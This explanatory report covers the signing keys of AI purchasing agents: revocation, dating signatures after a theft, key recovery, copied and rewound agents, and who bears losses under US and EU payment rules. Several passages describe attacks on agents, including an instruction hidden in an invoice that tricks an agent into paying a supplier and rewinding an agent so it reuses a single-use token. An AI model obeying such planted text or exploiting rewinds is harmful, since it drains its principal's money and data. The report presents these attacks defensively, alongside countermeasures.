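All 17 cases gave the expected results, and a separately written checker agreed with them. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified to look consistent. No outside service took part, so the tests cover the logic but not whether real banks would cooperate. The certificate doesn't reverse payments that a service accepted before its fence.

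An "indeterminate" answer is useful to the purchasing firm because it shows where money or data may still be at risk. The manager should cancel every scheduled payment and keep the balance out of reach until each service has confirmed its fence. The bank could prevent most of the problem by checking the grant when it accepts the instruction and again when it pays.

### Sub-agents with another source of authority

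Cutting off every sub-agent that the stolen key authorized may stop honest work. Suppose the purchasing agent and a billing agent have each separately authorized the same helper to look up suppliers. When the purchasing agent loses its authority, the helper should stop working for it but may continue working for the billing agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a system for revoking permissions between agents, treat these permissions as arrows leading from the people or firms that first gave authority. An agent is authorised if at least one unbroken path of arrows reaches it. Withdrawing a permission should therefore cut off exactly those agents that had a path before and have none afterwards:

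agents to cut off = (agents reachable before) − (agents reachable after removing the arrow)

VERA sends signed evidence of the remaining paths, so that another company can check the result without asking a central server.

The researchers ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, using LangGraph, a toolkit for building systems of agents. In 320 cases, they withdrew one permission from an agent that still had another. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, whereas the simple method of revoking everything below the withdrawn permission always cut it off. A second common method, which stops at the boundary of one company's system, missed agents that should have lost their authority in all 880 cases where the effects crossed that boundary. These were controlled workflows, so the results don't show how common shared helpers are in practice. VERA doesn't deliver the revocations,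 so it depends on the delivery and enforcement that Liu, Yu and Zhang studied.

If the thief has taken two keys, the firm must remove both agents' permissions in one calculation. Suppose the purchasing and billing agents ran on the same machine and the thief copied both keys. Removing either agent's permission alone leaves the helper authorised through the other. A program that calculates the two results separately and then combines them would not cut off the helper. This shortcut failed to cut off at least one agent in about 21% of nearly 40,000 random tests.

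VERA can withdraw several permissions at once, but someone has to name each one. Liu, Yu and Jiang note that revoking all of an agent's authority is appropriate when its key has been stolen. The firm should remove every permission to and from the purchasing agent, then use the path calculation to decide which helpers keep their authority. Any sub-agent that the thief appointed with the stolen key has no other path, so it loses its authority. A helper that keeps its authority may still have the thief's jobs in its queue, and the firm should cancel them or get new approval from the billing agent.

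### Which signatures to honour afterwards

The firm may know when it revoked the key but not when the thief took it. If a manager issued the key at 9 a.m. on Monday and revoked it at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the theft could have happened at any time in those 53 hours. The date written inside a payment or contract doesn't prove when it was signed, because a thief can enter any date.

What matters is when someone independent first saw the signature:

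| When the signature provably existed | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Before the earliest possible theft | Honour it |
| Between the earliest possible theft and the revocation | Compare it with purchase orders, deliveries and other records that the agent couldn't edit |
| Only after the revocation, or nobody can prove when | Refuse it unless the manager confirms it with the owner key |

If the firm found evidence that the key was still safe on Tuesday evening, for example, the doubtful period would shrink to less than a day. Each hour the firm can rule out leaves fewer payments and contracts to check by hand.

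A trusted timestamp can provide the independent date. The signer or recipient sends a hash of the signed document to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the result. If the key was stolen on Tuesday, the thief can't have signed a document with a genuine stamp from Monday. Stamps can't be obtained retroactively, so the bank would have to stamp every important instruction when it arrives. The stamp also has to be securely attached to the signature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that someone could replace the timestamps in C2PA files without detection, and that some programs accepted conflicting timestamps.

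Figuera's protocol dates signatures by when the public log added them. After a service's key is revoked, owners reject any receipt that the log added at or after the revocation, whatever date is written inside it, and continue to accept earlier ones. The same rule would work for an agent's signatures, except that it would still accept forgeries logged between the theft and the revocation. The firm could move the cutoff back to the earliest time the theft could have happened, but it would then also reject genuine signatures logged after that time.

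Logs also help the firm reconstruct what the thief did, but only if the thief couldn't rewrite them. Many logs link each entry to the previous one by a hash, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that this protects entries written before a break-in, but not those an intruder writes afterwards. It also warns that anyone relying on logs such as Amazon's cloud records must trust their operator, which is a problem if the operator is a party to the dispute.

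Outside witnesses can reduce that dependence. In the design Ghosh uses, a witness signs a summary of the log only if it agrees with every summary the witness has already seen, so an operator who shows the bank one history and the firm another risks being caught. Ganesan's authenticator includes the latest link of its log in every signature, so each service the agent uses holds some evidence that the agent's machine can't erase.

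Genuine log entries can still be incomplete or outdated evidence. Figuera points out that a log could return ten genuine receipts and withhold ten others without failing any check. Downloading the whole log, or having services publish to several logs, makes withholding receipts harder. Ghosh tested a system with 712 false messages between agents, and it wrongly accepted ten, all of which cited real events that later events had undone. An approval logged on Monday may have been revoked by Wednesday, so anyone judging a disputed payment also has to check the list of revocations.

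## Replacing a lost key without giving a thief a second way in

Losing an agent's key, unlike having it stolen, usually causes only some downtime. If the disk that holds the purchasing agent's signing key fails, the manager makes a new key pair for the agent, signs a grant for it with the owner key, and revokes the old grant in case a copy of the old key turns up.

A lost owner key takes longer to replace. The bank still knows who the firm is, so a director can take company papers to a branch and register a new public key. On a public blockchain, there is no bank to do this. If the owner of a simple wallet dies without sharing the key, the contents become permanently inaccessible. *Phoenix* (2021), which describes a design for a safer kind of wallet, cites a 2019 estimate that 20% of all bitcoin mined had been lost. *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) cites a much lower estimate of $7.3 billion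 by June 2020. At that month's price of roughly $9,000, a fifth of all bitcoin would have been worth over $30 billion. These estimates are rough because nobody can tell a lost coin from one whose owner is waiting to sell.

An agent's key should never be the only key to anything valuable. The money should sit in an account that the owner key controls, and the agent's key should have only a grant. The agent's key then needs no backup, because the owner key can authorize a replacement with one signature and a backup would give a thief another copy to steal. The owner key needs a means of recovery, but a thief may be able to use that too.

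### Ways to recover the owner key

| Method | What the firm does after a loss | How a thief could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copy | Uses the copy | Finds the copy and signs as the firm |
| Split backup | Collects enough parts to rebuild the key | Collects the same number of parts, or copies the key while the firm rebuilds it |
| Guardians | Asks several trusted people to name a new key together | Poses as the manager, or corrupts enough guardians |
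| Successor key, committed to in advance | Switches to the successor | Steals the successor too |
| Delay during which the old key can object | Requests a new key and waits | Requests one while the manager is away, or uses a stolen old key to block the firm's request |

**Backups.** A crypto wallet's backup is often a recovery phrase of 12 or 24 words. *SoK* (2023), a survey of wallets, lists both lengths among its recovery methods. If the phrase is on paper in a safe, anyone who opens the safe can use it, and the firm may never learn that someone has read it.

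A backup can be split so that one part is useless alone. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) gives a rule for accounts that need m out of n keys, which also holds for split backups. The owner can lose up to n − m keys, and a thief can copy up to m − 1, without the owner losing access or the thief gaining it. If any two of three parts are enough, the firm can survive one lost part and one copied part.

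Splitting a key into parts and requiring all of them makes theft harder, but losing one part makes the key unusable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic society for cryptographers, split the key for decrypting its election results among three trustees. It required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee lost his part, and the association had to hold the election again. The new election needs only two of the three parts, so two trustees could now collude. A new key could not have saved the first election, because the votes were already encrypted to the old one.

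The firm might appoint its lawyer, its accountant and a director as guardians. Any two of them could name a new owner key, but guardians can't sign payments. If a thief fools two guardians, the firm will find out because its own key will stop working, whereas it might not notice if a thief copied a backup. A convincing phone call about a lost device may be enough to fool them, without any technical skill. Guardians should call back on a number they already have, and the firm should replace any guardian who leaves.

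**A successor key.** If a key can authorise its own replacement, a thief who copies it can replace it with a key of his own and shut the firm out. A special key for making replacements only moves the problem, since that key will need replacing one day too. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)* (2019), a design for digital identities, deals with this by "pre-rotation":

1. The firm makes two key pairs at the start. It publishes the current public key, but only a hash of the next one.
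2. It signs with the current key and keeps the next one offline.
3. To replace the current key, it reveals the next public key and signs the change with the matching secret key. Verifiers check that the revealed key matches the published hash.
4. The same message contains a hash of the key that will come after that.

A thief with the current key can't complete the third step, because he lacks the next key and can't work it out from the hash. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, explains that a firm first signs with each replacement key when it authorises the change. A thief would have to be watching at that moment or watch continuously. This protection disappears if the firm stores both keys in one folder. If the firm loses the next key, it can keep signing but can no longer replace the current key.

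**A delay** can give the owner time to undo a thief's changes. The AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, lets an account have several rotation keys, which can change the account's other keys. According to AT Protocol's *account recovery*, these keys are ranked by priority, and the owner has 72 hours to use a higher-ranked key to override a change made with a lower-ranked one. A central directory timestamps each change, as PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* describes, so a thief can't backdate one to use up the 72 hours. The same window applies if someone permanently deactivates the account.

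Without the order of priority, a thief with a copy of the old key could veto every attempt to replace it. But the order helps a thief who has the highest-priority key. By default, the company that hosts the account holds its only rotation key, so users who want to be able to object must add a key of their own. They also have to notice the thief's change within the 72 hours allowed, which may pass before anyone returns to work if the thief acts on the Friday evening before a long weekend.

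### One, two and three copies compared

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) gives a way to compare backup arrangements. Each key is safe, lost, leaked (the owner and a thief both have it) or stolen (only the thief has it). An arrangement fails if the owner can't get in or if a thief can.

Suppose each copy of a key, or each part of a split key, has a 5% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of leaking over a year, independently of the others. With two identical copies, the owner is locked out only if both are lost, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A thief needs only one copy, and the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%.

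The table also gives the expected yearly cost for two keys. The first is the only key to a crypto wallet holding $50,000, and losing it or having it stolen costs the full amount. The second is the purchasing agent's key, where a loss costs $20 for a new grant and a theft costs the $1,000 cap.

| Arrangement | Owner locked out | Thief gets in | Yearly cost, only key to $50,000 | Yearly cost, agent's key |
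|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 1% | $3,000 | $11 |
| Two copies, either works | 0.25% | 1.99% | $1,120 | $20 |
| Three copies, any one works | 0.01% | 2.97% | $1,491 | $30 |
| Two parts, both needed | 9.75% | 0.01% | $4,880 | $2 |
| Three parts, any two needed | 0.73% | 0.03% | $377 | Under $1 |
| Three parts, all needed | 14.26% | 0.0001% | $7,131 | $3 |

A second copy makes sense for the wallet key but nearly doubles the expected cost for the agent's key. Even for the wallet key, a third copy is worse than two, because the extra chance of theft outweighs the small remaining chance of losing everything. Splitting looks good for the agent's key as well, but these figures don't include the work of combining the parts for every payment.

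Requiring any two of three parts gives the lowest total risk here, about 0.75%, and Eyal found it the best use of three keys in many realistic settings. The 0.75% figure depends on the parts failing independently. If all three are in one office, a 1% chance of a fire destroying the building is by itself a larger risk.

Adding a second key can also be useless. If a key has a 1% chance each of being lost, leaked or stolen outright, a single key fails 3% of the time. Two keys fail about 4% of the time, whether the owner needs both or either one. Three keys, with any two needed, fail about 0.2% of the time. Eyal proves that an owner with two equally risky keys should ignore one of them whenever the chance of outright theft exceeds the difference between the chances of loss and leaking.

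Nobody has measured these chances well, and Eyal calls for studies of how often people lose keys. *Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) found that adding a few credentials that are easy to lose but hard to steal, such as passwords the owner memorizes and never writes down, can make a wallet many times less likely to fail. Forgetting such a password does little harm if the wallet has other ways in, and there is no written copy for a thief to find.

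### When a copy of the agent carries the key

Operators often copy agents, for example to try two approaches to a task or to share out a heavy load. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cloud service E2B can take a snapshot of a running agent's files and memory and start several new machines from it. If the signing key was in memory at the time, every new machine has it. The bank then sees the same key from all of them, and a thief who steals it from one machine can sign as any of them.

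If each copy of an agent gets its own key and the same grant as the original, the total budget multiplies, as it does when sub-agents' grants are counted separately. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's limit of 100 units becomes 200 when it produces two successors. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that can copy themselves, gives a copy a grant no wider than the original's, but that alone would not prevent the doubling.

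Zhu and Wang keep the accounts in a ledger outside the agents. When an agent forks, the ledger divides its remaining budget among the copies and cuts off the original in the same step. If the purchasing agent has spent $250 of its $1,000, two copies could get $375 each. Withdrawing the original's authority also cuts off every descendant, including any that were offline at the time, because the ledger checks a descendant's ancestry when it next makes a request.

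The ledger gave the expected answer in all 32 prepared cases. A simplified rule that checked each copy separately got 29 right and missed the copied budget. Other tests crashed the program at 16 points while it was replacing one agent with another, and it always recovered with exactly one of them active. The prototype doesn't check signatures or whether a caller has the right key, so a bank using this design would have to add those checks.

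The design in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) derives an agent's neural network from its private key, so a firm could not replace a stolen key without replacing the agent. Suzuki built a small agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain and computed all 416 of its network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the key. The blockchain rejects the agent's next step if the weights don't match, which prevents someone from substituting a different network under the same identity. But two copies with the same key behaved identically in Suzuki's test, so a thief with the key could rebuild the agent as well as sign for it.

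### Old backups that bring back old authority

Many agent programs can return to an earlier saved state after an error. This restores the agent's memory but doesn't undo what it has already done in the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) describes a dishonest employee who asks an agent to delete one customer's data. A manager approves, and the agent receives a token that should work once. After the deletion, the employee rewinds the agent to the moment before it used the token and tells it to delete another customer's data. Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only the token's signature, but the service rejected every attempt when it kept a list of used tokens.

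Rewinding can also repeat a payment. In another test, an agent paid a supplier, crashed and returned to its state before the payment. It then paid again with a newly generated reference number, so the simulated bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all ten trials with the rewind and none of the ten without it. A supplier who controls a service that the agent calls, such as one that confirms receipts, could cause the crash on purpose. The bank can prevent the second payment by refusing to pay twice for the same reference, if the agent doesn't choose that reference. The invoice number in the firm's purchase order would work.

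A crash while an agent is replacing its key can leave an extra credential active. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent asks a cloud service for a new credential but crashes before recording it. When the agent is restored to its earlier state, it asks again and gets a second one. The first still works, but nobody will revoke it because nobody has a record of it. After every restore, the firm should compare the service's list of active credentials with its own records.

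Restoring the system that issues or stores credentials is riskier still. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp's Vault, a widely used secrets store, in which a single-use token reappeared after a restore and nobody could revoke it. If the purchasing firm restores its issuer from Monday's backup, it may lose a revocation made on Tuesday. The firm should keep its revocation list elsewhere and reapply it before the issuer signs anything.

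Zhu and Wang's ledger treats a restored agent as a new one that needs fresh approval. In one test an agent had spent 90 of its 100 units, and its successor could spend only the remaining 10. The firm can follow the same rule by leaving signing keys out of its backups. A restored agent then starts without a key, and the manager decides whether to give it one.

### An agent that locked out its developers

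Some developers want only the agent to have its keys. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. Its developers wanted to prove that no human was posting in its name, so they ran it in a secure enclave, the kind of isolated environment custodians use to protect keys.

The wallet was simple because the enclave generated its key and never released it. The developers already knew the X account's password, so the program had to take over the account. It changed the password of the linked email account, which had no recovery options, and then the X password. It also removed any phone number and connected apps and ended all other sessions. The enclave then named the account in its signed statement, which outsiders could check against the published code.

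Each of these steps closed a route that a thief might have used to reset the password, but it closed that route to the developers too. They could still unplug the machine, which would stop the agent but not return the account. As a second safeguard, the program would print the account's credentials to a log after seven days, so that an administrator could recover the account or pass it to a new agent. A thief who could read the log at that point would also get the account.

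The post describes this timed release for the account credentials, not for the wallet's key. If that key exists only in the enclave, a hardware failure would make the ether permanently inaccessible.

The purchasing firm can use an enclave without taking that risk if the money stays in an account under the owner key. The enclave creates the agent's key and never releases it. If the machine fails, the manager signs a grant for a key in another enclave, and nobody needs to recover the old key.

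## Who bears the loss

A new key lets the agent work again, but it doesn't bring back money a thief has taken. Caps and expiry dates limit the loss. Who bears it depends on the kind of account, the contracts between the parties and how the thief got the money.

Suppose the purchasing agent's grant has a cumulative cap of $1,000, and a criminal uses all of it in five payments of $200 to a dishonest supplier. The criminal could copy the agent's signing key and make the payments directly, or hide an instruction in an invoice that tricks the agent into making them. The table shows who would probably bear the loss under the rules in force in December 2026, for the firm's account and several other accounts.

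| Where the money was | Key thief takes $1,000 | Tricked agent spends $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's US bank account | The firm, if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure | The firm |
| A US consumer's bank account | The bank, except for $50 if the consumer reports promptly | Probably the consumer |
| A US consumer's credit card | The card issuer or the shop, except for $50 at most | Depends partly on the card network |
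| An EU consumer's bank account | The bank, except for up to €50 | Probably the consumer |
| Crypto held by an EU custodian | The custodian, if the thief got the key there | Probably the customer |
| Crypto in the owner's own wallet | The owner | The owner |

The last column is less certain because it applies rules written for people to software. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no law in force in the US, EU or UK that was written for purchases by AI agents. No court seems to have settled the matter either.

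### What each party could have prevented

A fair rule might put the loss on whoever could most easily have prevented it. Several parties could have prevented part of either theft:

| Party | Against the key thief | Against the tricked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Set a lower cap, revoke the key sooner | Set a lower cap, list items and prices in the grant |
| Agent's operator, who runs the program | Keep the key out of the agent's files | Keep strangers' text away from the agent |
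| Custodian, if there is one | Keep the key from being copied | Refuse payments that match no purchase order |
| Verifier | Refuse payments over the cap or after revocation | Refuse payments over the cap |
| Payment provider | Query or delay unusual payments | Query or delay unusual payments |

One party may have several of these roles. The purchasing firm is both principal and operator, and its bank is both verifier and payment provider.

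The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Electronic Signatures* (2002), a template for national laws, comes close to dividing losses this way. Article 8 requires the holder of a signing key to take reasonable care to prevent its unauthorised use. If the holder knows that the key has been compromised, or knows of circumstances that create a substantial risk of this, it must make reasonable efforts without undue delay to warn anyone likely to rely on its signatures. Losing a laptop that holds the key would probably require a warning, even if nobody had yet misused the key.

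Verifiers also have duties under Article 11, which requires them to take reasonable steps to check a signature. If a certificate supports the signature, they must also check whether it has been revoked and observe any limits on it. A grant that names the agent's key may well count as a certificate, in which case a bank that ignored the grant's cap would be responsible for that failure.

A firm that left its key in an unencrypted file would struggle to show reasonable care. But the Model Law says only that a party "shall bear the legal consequences" of failing in its duties. It sets no amount, doesn't say who pays if everyone was careful, and leaves consumer protection law in place. It also defines the signatory as a person, so the duties fall on the firm rather than its agent. It is unclear whether the firm must give notice when its agent is tricked, because nobody else ever had the key.

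### A firm's bank account in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 states and the District of Columbia have adopted in nearly the same form, governs commercial payments in the United States. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, the main test is whether the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure for checking payment orders, agreed in advance with the customer. If the bank did so in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

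The dispute over the key thief's $1,000 would therefore be about the quality of the bank's security checks. Under section 4A-202, a court must consider the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the other procedures the bank offered, and those that similar banks and customers use. Checking the signature, the grant's limits and whether the grant had been revoked would probably be enough, but checking only the signature might not be if similar banks check more.

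A firm can also weaken its own position by turning down a safer procedure. Suppose the bank offers to have the manager confirm every payment, and the firm declines because it wants the agent to work overnight. If the bank's offer was commercially reasonable and the firm agrees in writing to be bound by payments made under the weaker procedure, the law treats that procedure as commercially reasonable too.

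Section 4A-203 lets the firm recover the money even if the bank did everything right, but only if the firm proves that the thief was not someone it had entrusted with its payments, did not get into its payment systems, and did not get what he needed to beat the security procedure from a source the firm controlled. If the thief copied the key from the agent's server, the firm can't prove the last condition, whether or not it was careless. If he took the key from an outside custodian, the firm could argue that it didn't control the source. The bank would reply that the firm had chosen the custodian and entrusted it with its payments.

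The limits in the grant can also shift part of the loss to the bank, because a bank must comply with written agreements and instructions that restrict which payments it accepts. If its running total lags and it pays $200 beyond the $1,000 cap, it should bear that $200, provided it received the instruction in time to act on it. In the earlier minute-by-minute example, the thief took $600 after the manager revoked the grant, because one of the bank's servers was still using a saved copy. Three minutes may or may not have given the bank a reasonable opportunity to act, so the firm's contract should state how many minutes the bank has to act on a revocation.

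If the agent was tricked, the firm's position is at least as weak, because the firm had authorised the agent to pay this supplier and the payments came from the firm's own systems, within the grant. The firm bears the loss unless the bank broke its own procedure. It can still claim the money back from the supplier if it can find the supplier and prove the fraud.

The firm also generally loses the right to object to a payment if it doesn't do so within one year of the bank notifying it.

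### A consumer's bank account in the United States

If the agent pays from a person's own bank account, a federal rule called Regulation E applies. It caps what the consumer owes for unauthorised transfers, and the cap rises with late notice. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, gives these figures for a lost or stolen access device, such as a card or PIN:

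| When the consumer tells the bank | The most the consumer owes |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | The amounts above, plus everything taken after the 60 days and before the notice |

The higher amounts apply only if the bank shows that earlier notice would have prevented the later transfers.

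Suppose a consumer learns on Monday that someone has stolen her agent's key. The thief makes two $200 payments on Tuesday and three on Thursday, and she tells the bank on Friday. Without the cap, she would owe $50 of Tuesday's $400 and all $600 of Thursday's, but the cap limits the total to $500. If the thief had made all five payments on Tuesday, she would owe $50, because her delay would not have added to the loss.

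The two days start when she learns of the theft. If she doesn't notice for two weeks, the thief may take far more, but she still owes only $50 if she then reports promptly. The 60-day limit affects people who never read their statements. If one $200 payment appears on a statement and the other four are made after the 60 days, she could owe $800 for those four plus $50 for the first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. According to its *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, neither a consumer's carelessness, even writing the PIN on the card, nor a contract with the bank can raise the caps. She would therefore seem to owe nothing extra for leaving a signing key in an unencrypted file. This rule is much more generous to her than the Model Law's duty of reasonable care.

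An agent's signing key may not count as an access device. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* includes cards, PINs and "other means that may be used by a consumer" to start a transfer, but here the agent uses the key, not the consumer. If the key isn't an access device, the $50 and $500 liability amounts don't apply, and the consumer owes nothing if she reports the unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement.

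Under another passage in the same commentary, if a consumer gives an access device and authority to "a person (such as a family member or co-worker)" who then exceeds that authority, she is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. If an agent counts as such a person, a consumer whose agent was tricked owes the whole $1,000. But she never gave the key thief any authority, and the commentary treats access gained through fraud or robbery as unauthorised.

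Lawyers disagree about how far this passage reaches. Goodwin considers disputes between a user and a bank largely settled. On this view, users who share their credentials are liable for the resulting payments, whether a person or a program makes them, unless the user had told the bank she was withdrawing permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group of retail banks, is more cautious and concludes only that consumers "may be liable for mistakes their agents make". Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe.

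Banks currently seem to have the stronger argument, because both obvious readings favour them. If the agent counts as a person, the consumer gave it authority. If it is only a tool, a bank can say that the consumer made the payment herself, as she does when software pays her bills automatically. Her best reply is that the attacker who planted the instruction started the transfer without anyone's authority. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance that establishes which reading applies.

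### Credit cards and network rules

Credit cards come under a different federal rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, including a key thief's purchases, to $50. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the card networks have voluntarily reduced this to zero.

Regulation Z counts a purchase as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, which would leave the cardholder responsible for what a tricked agent bought. The cardholder can still dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. The card issuer must credit her after a reasonable investigation, but in practice the merchant bears the loss. Large merchants can pass that risk to the agent's platform by contract, while small ones often lack the bargaining power.

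Card networks have begun to write their own rules. Visa's rulebook of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for any actions of an "Agentic Payment Provider", its term for a platform whose agents pay by card. It adds no new dispute procedure, so the existing ones still apply. American Express, by contrast, has committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* (2026). The same $1,000 loss might therefore fall on the customer with Visa and on the network with American Express, if American Express accepts that a purchase made by a tricked agent is erroneous. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, another law firm's analysis, expects private arrangements like these to shape disputes long before courts or legislatures settle the law.

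### European payment rules

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which still applies in the EU, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment, but a consumer may have to bear up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen payment instrument. A consumer who acted fraudulently or with gross negligence bears the whole loss. Businesses can agree to give up much of this protection, so the purchasing firm would have to check its contract with the bank.

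A new Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will replace these rules, but not soon. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the European Parliament's economic committee approved the text by 45 votes to two, after the Council of the EU adopted its position in October 2026. The full Parliament is provisionally scheduled to vote on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main rules on fraud refunds will begin between November 2028 and January 2029.

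Under the PSR, banks must refund unauthorised payments by the end of the next business day, unless they have objective grounds to suspect fraud or gross negligence. Consumers also gain a right to a full refund when a fraudster impersonates their payment provider, if they promptly tell the provider and the police. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that the provider will have to prove any fraud or gross negligence by the consumer.

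These changes would help when a key is stolen, but probably not when the agent is tricked. Under EU law, the test is whether the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, and a signature within the grant is likely to meet that test. The new refund right doesn't cover a false invoice from a supplier, because the fraudster isn't posing as the payment provider. If the hidden instruction posed as a message from the bank, it would have deceived the agent and not the consumer, and a court will probably have to decide whether the refund right covers that.

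The UK Treasury has consulted on whether AI agents require changes to the rules on consent and liability. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and Chargeflow found no published response by 16 November.

### A crypto custodian's liability

The owner of a simple crypto wallet has no bank to complain to if the key is stolen. If the owner used a professional custodian in the EU, Article 75 of the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) makes the custodian liable when customers lose crypto-assets, or the means of access to them, through an incident attributable to the custodian. Liability is capped at the market value of the lost assets at the time of the loss. If a thief takes ether worth $1,000 and its price doubles before the claim is settled, the customer can recover only $1,000 under this rule.

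A break-in at the custodian would normally be attributable to the custodian. The article excludes events that the custodian can show were independent of its service or operations, such as a fault in the blockchain itself. A custodian would probably use this exclusion if an intruder on the agent's machine used the agent's login to request signatures, or if someone tricked the agent into requesting them, because in both cases the custodian signed what its customer's system asked it to sign. The customer's best answer would be that the request broke a limit the custodian had agreed to enforce. MiCA therefore gives a firm another reason to have the custodian enforce the limits as well as hold the key.

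MiCA covers crypto-assets, so it would not help the purchasing firm if a custodian lost a key used to authorise payments from an ordinary bank account. The firm's claim against the custodian would depend on the contract.

### What mandates and receipts prove

In any of these disputes, somebody has to show what the principal allowed and what happened. AP2's mandates, the signed grants for agents' purchases, are partly meant for this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* combines them with receipts, which the merchant and its payment processor return after accepting or rejecting a purchase. Anyone judging a dispute takes these steps:

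1. Verify the checkout mandate by the rules the merchant should have followed.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which lists what it sold.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of that checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate, using the same checkout hash.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the hash of that payment mandate.

If every step succeeds, the records prove that someone approved the limits, that the named key signed this purchase within them, and that the merchant and processor accepted it, but not that the agent made the purchase. Records from the key thief's purchase or the tricked agent's would also pass all five steps. AP2's specification calls the result a "non-repudiable picture of the transaction", but the principal can still truthfully deny having wanted the purchase.

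The records help more in disputes about the limits. If the thief paid $300 under a $200 cap, the mandate shows that the verifier should have refused the payment. The cap helps the principal here, as it does under Article 4A.

The firm needs evidence from outside the mandates to tell a thief from a tricked agent. If a custodian held the key and its log contains no request for the disputed signature, somebody probably copied the key. If the log does contain the request, and the agent's saved input contains an invoice with a hidden instruction, the agent was more likely tricked into requesting the signature. Logs are stronger evidence if an outside party has timestamped them.

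Under article 6 of the Model Law, a signature counts as reliable if, among other conditions, only the signatory controlled the key at the time of signing. A copied key fails that condition, and anyone may bring evidence that a signature was unreliable, but it is hard for the principal to prove that a copy existed.

The right party also has to be able to get the records. AP2 sends both receipts to the shopping agent, so a thief running his own program would receive them. The owner would have to ask the merchant for the checkout records and the credential provider for the payment receipt. AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records or how to retrieve them. Visa requires order confirmations to be available for at least 120 days, but a firm with a year to object to a bank payment should keep its records for at least that year.

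A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a banking conference. Separating records of authorisation and spending can also allow fraud. Bucci, Caballero and Karp, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, describe a system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid set of permissions. The designers fixed this with one signature covering both. This is another reason for each of the purchasing agent's payment instructions to name the grant that authorises it.

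Racioppi tries to give a signed grant a definite legal meaning by modelling it on the contract of mandate in Italian civil law, under which one person acts in another's name. A principal could approve a refused action afterwards, and the system would log that approval without altering the original entry. Racioppi plans to use qualified timestamps, which EU law presumes accurate. Racioppi acknowledges that treating these grants as legal acts of delegation is "not settled doctrine". Even if courts accepted that treatment, a grant would establish what authority the agent had, but not whether the agent used it sensibly.

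### Contracts, insurance and voluntary repayment

Where the law leaves the loss with the principal, a contract may still shift it. Software service agreements commonly limit the provider's liability to the fees the customer paid over some period. If the purchasing firm pays its custodian $30 a month and the contract limits liability to 12 months of fees, the firm can recover at most $360 of the $1,000. If a single break-in exposed the keys of all 40 of its agents, the limit could still be $360, while the loss would be $40,000. The firm should check the contract for exceptions to the limit, such as gross negligence or a breach of security.

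The outcome of disputes with the company that provides the agent is harder to predict. Goodwin expects courts to decide them case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition. A tricked agent raises a similar question, since few users would think to tell it to ignore instructions hidden in invoices.

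*Who Said 'Buy'?*, an October 2026 Mondaq article for company lawyers, recommends checking how contracts divide responsibility when an agent exceeds its instructions or is compromised. It also recommends that the contract give the buyer access to the agent's logs, because without them the buyer might be unable to show what happened inside a system that another company runs.

A thief who uses a stolen API key runs up a bill for the key's owner instead of moving money out of an account, and the payment rules above don't directly cancel that debt. The Mexican developers whose Gemini key was stolen had to rely on Google's terms and goodwill.

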